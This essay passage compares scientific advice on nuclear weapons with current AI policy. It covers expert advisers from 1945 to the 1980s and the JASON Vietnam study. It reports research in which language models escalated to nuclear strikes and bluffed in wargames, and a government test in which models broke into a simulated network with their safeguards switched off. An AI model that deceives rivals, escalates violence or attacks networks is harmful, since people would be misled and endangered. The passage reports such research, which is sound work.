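Researchers have used simulated crises to see what language models would recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single model controlled eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from waiting or sending a message to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

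All five models escalated at some point in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up their arms. A few runs ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They announced their intentions before choosing their actions, which allowed them to bluff, and they did. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession. One model, GPT-5.2, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when given a deadline.

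The finding about deadlines is probably the most useful, because a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have judged that model safe. The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how likely a real war is. Payne wrote the scenarios and included nuclear weapons among the options, no lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction. People also behave differently in games than in office. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this problem by giving the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China to models and to 214 national security experts. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

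These experiments are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can change with details its user might think unimportant. They cannot show that a model's advice would be worse than a frightened general's, because nobody has records of nuclear crises in which either made the final decision and used the weapons. Kahn and his colleagues lacked the same data in the 1960s.

### The calls to slow development

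On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating stronger ones. It sought the means to slow this development but did not call for a halt.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in September he called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

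David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a new competitor with $50 million might give up. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would delay the most advanced companies first and would help them only if it also held back the rivals who were catching up.

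Amodei may still be right about the danger despite his interest in the outcome, and measurements made outside the companies can help to settle that. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers attack. Zero Energy imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not planned any way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had first seen a model defeat its small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

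The institute also said the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. These conditions are reasons to give the result less weight, but not to reject it. The trend is harder to discount, since the earlier model failed on the same network.

The test measured what the models can do to a network, but governments still have to judge who would use that ability and against whom. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. But a company under attack might notice after the first few, or might already have used the same model to find and repair its weaknesses. The result also cannot show whether delaying new models would help. If an American laboratory is six months ahead of a foreign rival and waits 90 days before each new generation, its lead disappears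 after two generations unless the rival waits too. Strauss and the GAC also disagreed about whether holding back would help in 1949, when neither knew what the Soviet Union would do.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country trying to dominate others through AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage its data centres, and that this threat could restrain the great powers as the fear of nuclear retaliation did during the Cold War. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction.

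The threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* resembles nuclear deterrence in one respect, since each government would have to guess how far a secretive rival had got. But a government with a second-strike force can wait until after an attack to respond, while this threat works only if a government acts before its rival's project succeeds. That is closer to what nuclear strategists called preventive war. A government that misread the signs might attack a data centre that was no danger to it.

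Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likens AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon. Civilian uses support his view. Civilian agencies and the armed forces were using closely related versions of Claude, whereas a hydrogen bomb has no use in office work. After the dispute over autonomous weapons, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its use of Claude, and the Treasury stopped using it.

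Private ownership also changes the adviser's position. The American government owned the bomb, the materials and the secrets, so Truman could overrule the GAC and order the work to continue. The Pentagon has to buy its AI, and a company that disagrees can refuse to sell. This gives the company more power than Oppenheimer had, as long as no competitor will take the contract. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several companies quickly, which should leave any one company with less power.

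Hegseth's worry about dependence extends beyond AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes proposals from SpaceX and other companies to own the Golden Dome missile defence and license it to the Pentagon. Congress appears to have ruled that out, but did not address similar arrangements for surveillance and targeting software.

Commercial interest was present in the Cold War too, as the aircraft companies' fight over Atlas showed, but most of the physicists who argued about the hydrogen bomb did not stand to make a fortune from the decision. AI executives may stand to make one, and the effect on their advice is not always obvious. Anthropic says the blacklisting that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but a reputation for caution might win it other customers.

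AI develops quickly, so advice about it goes out of date sooner than advice about nuclear weapons did. The GAC's 1949 report was still relevant three years later, when the first hydrogen bomb exploded, whereas AI companies release new models many times a year. Even after the Pentagon begins its assessments, it will be required to assess only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful model that a few specialists use.

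AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how easily it can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who steals them, or downloads them after the developer releases them, can run the model on suitable computers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, conclude that attempts to stop AI from spreading would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

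Their argument is most convincing for models that already exist. Training a new frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find and count these much more easily than copies of a model file. The nuclear precedent is therefore more useful for an agreement to slow the training of stronger models, of the kind described in the employees' letter, than for controlling models after their release.

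## How the cases compare, and what technical expertise adds to strategic judgement

Across these cases, the advisers' technical claims held up much better than their strategic ones, as far as anyone can tell, though many of the strategic claims were never tested.

| Advice | Question | Technical claims | Strategic claims | Did the decision follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target Committee, 1945 | Which cities to bomb, and how high the bomb should explode | Right about the height at Hiroshima; far too low on the Nagasaki bomb's yield | No verdict possible; historians dispute why Japan surrendered | Yes, except for Kyoto |
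| GAC, 1949 | Whether to develop the hydrogen bomb | Right about the odds of success; wrong about small versions | No verdict possible; nobody tried restraint | No |
| Oppenheimer on battlefield weapons, 1948–1952 | How to defend Western Europe | Right | Wrong once the Soviet Union had similar weapons | In part; the Air Force rejected sparing cities |
| Lincoln summer study, 1952 | How to defend American cities | Right | Right about bombers, but missiles soon bypassed the radars | Yes |
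| Von Neumann's committee, 1954 | Whether an intercontinental missile was practical | Right | Partly right about a Soviet lead | Yes |
| RAND on bomber bases, 1954 | Where to base bombers | Mostly right | Right that bombers needed protection; no verdict possible on whether the Soviet Union would have attacked | In part |
| Kistiakowsky, 1960 | Whether the first SIOP used sound methods | Right | He made few | The plan took effect, as he advised; the methods changed little |
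| Physicists on a test ban, 1957–1963 | Whether to stop testing | Too optimistic about monitoring, then corrected | No verdict possible; testing went on underground | In part |
| Science advisers on missile defence, 1967 | Whether to build a large defence | Right | No verdict possible; neither country built one | Yes, but Johnson approved a thin system |
| Teller on the X-ray laser, 1983–1984 | None; he volunteered the advice | Wrong | Disputed | Work continued until 1992 |
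| Blackett, 1945 | Whether Britain should build the bomb | He made few | No verdict possible | No |
| Velikhov's committee, 1983–1987 | Whether to copy SDI | Right | Right | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025–2026 | What limits to keep on military use of its AI | No verdict yet; it gave no error rates | No verdict yet | No |

Most of these cases are famous quarrels, so the proportions are weak evidence about scientific advice in general. Claims about deterrence are also unusually hard to check, because they predict that something will not happen. If the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one was about 64 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent if the annual chance was 3 per cent. The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War therefore favours the lower estimate by only about five to two, although the higher estimate of the annual risk is three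 times as high.

### Questions, rivals, interests and allies

The Target Committee did not ask whether to bomb a city, and its careful work on the height of the explosion could not make up for that. RAND's study of bases was more useful because Wohlstetter's team broadened the question the Air Force had asked. In *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics*, the political scientist Warner Schilling (1962) describes a tendency among scientists to take on the "whole problem". One scientist at MIT's wartime radar laboratory worked on something else whenever officials told him that the reason for a request was Washington's business.

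Radar came from an adviser who went beyond the question he was asked. In 1935 British officials asked the engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether electromagnetic radiation could destroy aircraft or their crews. He replied that it apparently could not, but that it might help with finding the aircraft, which would have to be done first. The British were preparing to defend against a strategic bombing campaign that, as Schilling notes, the German air force had not planned. Radar was still valuable because it could find enemy aircraft regardless of the strategy they were used for.

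But an adviser who insists on considering the whole problem must also address the parts he knows least about. At the Oppenheimer hearing, Gordon Gray asked Jerrold Zacharias whether an official could properly tell an electronics study to keep out of foreign policy. Zacharias answered that he would not direct a project that restricted. His air defence study benefited from this breadth, but his training in physics gave him no particular authority on foreign policy.

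Rival experts were most useful for catching technical mistakes. Von Neumann's colleagues made him tone down his warning about Soviet missiles, but the director of Teller's laboratory stopped corrections to Teller's claims about the X-ray laser. Experts who all agree can still be wrong. Schilling gives the example of German physicists who concluded that no country could build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and he admits that he has no good procedure for a policy-maker whose experts all agree.

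An adviser's interests are a less reliable guide to whether he will be right. Ramo and Wooldridge won a large contract as a result of the missile committee's advice, which was sound. Teller's laboratory stood to gain from the X-ray laser, and his advice about it was bad. The members of the GAC had no comparable stake in small hydrogen bombs but were still wrong about them. An adviser's stake in the answer is a good reason to check his claims, and such stakes did the most harm where nobody could check the claims.

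Powerful allies had more effect on whether a government took the advice than on whether the advice was right. Gardner and Schriever backed the missile from inside the Air Force, where almost nobody supported the proposal to spare Soviet cities. Yet Eisenhower approved the Arctic radars, which Air Force leaders had resisted, and Gorbachev took Velikhov's advice despite opposition from parts of his own defence industry. Support from a head of government could evidently replace support from a military service. Because there are so few cases, and several influences in each, nobody can say how much any one influence mattered.

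### Theories of scientific advice

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in 1962 that physicists' advice on the bomb followed from their politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay on his book of the same name, describes the three schools he identified. The control school, which began with the Franck Report, wanted international control of atomic energy. The finite containment school, which included most of the GAC, accepted nuclear weapons as a way to contain the Soviet Union but resisted ever more powerful ones. Teller and Lawrence belonged to the infinite containment school, which held that the arms race would continue until the political quarrel behind it ended. Gilpin thought governments would make fewer mistakes if "scientists of opposed political persuasions are pitted against one another".

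The test ban debate supports him on technical questions. Bethe, who wanted a ban, confirmed the theory of hidden explosions that Teller's co-author Latter had proposed. The two sides of the debate made no such progress on Soviet intentions. In August 1960 Bethe wrote that the Russians were sincere and "do not intend to cheat", a belief he based on the talks in Geneva. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), by a historian at SAC headquarters, points out that this was a political judgement. SAC had its own interest in the matter, but the point is correct, because the Soviet scientists Bethe met could tell him about seismographs but would not decide whether their government cheated.

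Gilpin's own book drew a similar objection. A review, *Mixing Science with Politics*, criticised him for presenting politically controversial views as objective truth and for never giving the good defence available to scientists who favoured a ban. If the review is right, a person who judges between two camps of experts also has opinions that someone needs to challenge.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a physicist, was more worried about the lone adviser. In *Science and Government* (1961) he warned against giving one scientist power beside a political leader who cannot judge the science. His main example was Lord Cherwell's estimate of the damage bombing would do to German housing. According to Snow, a postwar survey showed that it was ten times too high. Teller's letters of 1984 fit the warning well. Von Neumann is a counterexample, since the Air Force relied heavily on his forecast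 of a light warhead and he was right.

Snow also wanted more scientists throughout government because he thought they had unusual foresight. His own record was poor. In December 1960 he told American scientists it was certain that, unless countries restricted nuclear arms, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. Leo Szilard wrote in 1962 that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were "slim". The arms race continued, and no bomb exploded in war or by accident. Szilard may have been right about the odds and the world merely lucky, but Snow was wrong because he had said an explosion was certain.

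Albert Wohlstetter attacked such prophecies in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", a 1963 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that eminence in physics gave nobody special authority on strategy, which needed patient study of its own. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes him as saying in 1963 that people should be "extremely skeptical" of sweeping predictions tied to calls for urgent action. He had in mind both those who said "Disarm or face world annihilation" and those who wanted to destroy the Russians first.

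By this standard, he should have been suspicious of the Gaither report, which tied an alarming forecast to a call for urgent spending, but he had briefed the panel himself. His study of bases meets the standard better, because readers could see how the results changed with the number of Soviet bombs. Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, went further, arguing that the civilian strategists' expertise was inseparable from a political posture and arbitrary assumptions. Green's criticism is fair to the claim that Soviet leaders would attack "if and only if" they could destroy most of SAC, but not to the calculation of how many bombers would survive, which anyone could repeat with different assumptions.

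### How well experts forecast politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock later measured political foresight directly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as no change, a rise or a fall, and the experts gave a probability for each.

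Tetlock scored each forecast by adding up the squares of its errors, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who knows nothing and gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance scores 0.67. An expert who puts 90 per cent on one outcome and 5 per cent on each of the others scores 0.015 when right and about 1.7 when wrong, and so has to be right about 62 per cent of the time to beat the person who knows nothing.

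On average, the experts did about as well as the guesser and clearly worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did no better than experts from other fields. Events that the experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big theory to everything.

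Few of Tetlock's experts were physicists, and a study like his cannot score forecasts of nuclear war, because no such war has occurred. Much strategic advice is also conditional. The GAC's majority hoped that an American renunciation would set an example, but Truman did not renounce the weapon, so nobody can tell whether it would have. Tetlock's results are still a reason to distrust the confident claims in these cases, such as Teller's warning that the American situation would be "hopeless", but not to prefer the forecasts of generals or politicians, who face the same difficulty.

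### What historians have added

Some scholars think that experts mainly influenced how leaders thought, which would make a table of decisions misleading. *The emergence of cooperation* argues that a community of American experts created the shared idea of nuclear arms control. Because no nuclear war had happened, leaders' expectations of one depended on the experts' theories and models. The argument fits missile defence, where American scientists spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues why limits would be safer. But it is hard to test because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have concluded on their own.

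Historians can also exaggerate the importance of the people they study. Gregg Herken's *Counsels of War* (1985) is about the scientists and strategists who, in his view, helped determine American nuclear policy. When Solly Zuckerman complained that the book neglected Britain, Herken conceded in *The New York Review of Books* that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had given "vital impetus" to the treaty of 1963. Bethe and Teller had argued about a test ban for years, but the treaty also required political support.

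In *Arguments That Count* (2013), Rebecca Slayton argues that physicists dominated the debate on missile defence and taught officials to think about decoys and radar, while the difficulty of writing reliable software for such a system received much less attention. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI panel because he thought nobody could trust software whose first realistic test would be a nuclear war. The rest of the panel thought a more decentralised design would make the software manageable. Physicists alone could not have judged who was right, so a committee may contain rivals and still lack the relevant knowledge.

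### The JASON study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In March 1967 four members of JASON, the group of academic consultants to the Pentagon, issued a secret study of nuclear war in Vietnam, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967). They considered only attacks on military targets in the area of the fighting. They wanted to "avoid involvement with political and moral judgments". The study took three man-months, and they called almost all their conclusions tentative.

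The paper went through the possible targets one kind at a time. Airfields and bridges were good targets. Soldiers who moved in small groups under trees were not, because the Americans could seldom find them. Large bombs could block mountain trails by flattening the forest, but "a tree can only be blown down once". The paper assumed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two. Ten feet was a guess, chosen because one foot seemed too little and 100 too much. If the true figure had been one foot, the trails might have stayed closed for a year or more. This uncertainty made the conclusion weak, but the paper explained it.

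Their calculation about fallout was firmer. They assumed a man could absorb 40 rem, a measure of radiation dose, without noticeable effects. To give that dose to someone walking across a two-week-old belt of fallout, the Americans would need a megaton of fission yield for every 20 miles of front, and would have to renew the belt every two weeks. A 100-mile barrier would take 5 megatons each time, or 130 megatons a year. Civilians 200 miles downwind would receive roughly 400 rem over the year, which could kill them.

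Dyson and colleagues also examined earlier war games. Each nuclear weapon killed about 970 enemy soldiers in one RAND game and 670 in another, but about 100 in games at another institute, the Research Analysis Corporation. They thought the RAND figures were probably ten times too high. In one RAND game, 310,000 men moved through the mountains within days, which was not how the North Vietnamese fought. All the games were also far too short for a war that would last years.

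To estimate how many nuclear weapons a long campaign would use, the paper started with the more than 28,000 bombing sorties flown against North Vietnam in a year. A RAND study had equated one nuclear weapon with about twelve ordinary sorties, which gives about 2,400 weapons. The paper rounded this up to 3,000 a year, partly to allow for a 37-day pause in the bombing.

American forces were much easier to hit. They were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas, and about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each could practically end their ability to fight. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* concludes that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it alone used them, and would do it great military harm if the enemy could reply in kind. The second conclusion depended on whether Moscow or Beijing would supply the weapons. The paper gives reasons why Moscow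 might, such as its rivalry with China, but acknowledges that fear of a general war could deter both. A short section near the end also predicts that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

### What the authors left out

The study began with a moral objection. Gomer writes in *What is JASON?* that he and his co-authors wanted to show that using nuclear weapons would be "immoral folly", but knew that such arguments would "cut little ice" with those in power. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traces the study to a party in 1966 where a senior officer suggested it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". In an earlier interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Dyson identified the officer as Maxwell Taylor, President Johnson's military adviser. Dyson could not tell whether Taylor was joking.

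Weinberg explains in *What is JASON?* that raising ethical issues would have cast doubt on the group's impartiality, and that readers could make their own ethical judgements. He also says that the analysis was honest but its conclusions were much what the authors had expected, and that he would not have helped write it if he had expected different ones. The arithmetic can still be correct, but these authors would probably have written nothing if nuclear weapons had looked useful, and a Pentagon official could not have known that.

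There is little evidence that the study changed anything. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman recalls McNamara discussing the results of JASON's 1966 summer session, which included the nuclear study. McNamara had read the report and asked mostly about a proposed barrier of sensors. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that autumn, he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons and inferred that McNamara had stopped it. But Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director, did not remember any briefing on the study, and Dyson and Weinberg never learned of any effect. The idea had not gone away by February 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear options to relieve the besieged American base at Khe Sanh. Levi (2003), in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, writes that the option "was shelved" after the study, but concedes that nobody knows how seriously officials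 had considered it.

The GAC stated its moral objection openly in 1949. McMahon and the Joint Chiefs answered it, and Truman could see what the objection was when he rejected it. However, *Containing science*, a dissertation on scientists who opposed nuclear weapons, finds that the government questioned the loyalty of some who gave moral reasons. When others gave strictly technical reasons, the government promoted the equally technical arguments of scientists who favoured the weapons. Leaving morality out was therefore safer for advisers, but it did not reliably win the argument.

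It did not always protect the adviser's reputation either. The title of the JASON study became public long before its contents, and people assumed the study recommended nuclear war. In 1968, a student who had planned to work with Gomer announced that he could not.

A purely military argument can also stop applying when the military facts change. Dyson and colleagues estimated that the United States could protect major parts of its bases for about 10 per cent of what it had invested in them. If the Pentagon had done so, it would have removed much of their strongest argument, and the study contained no moral objection for officials to consider instead. The GAC's moral argument also weakened when smaller hydrogen bombs became practical, but it still applied to the largest ones.
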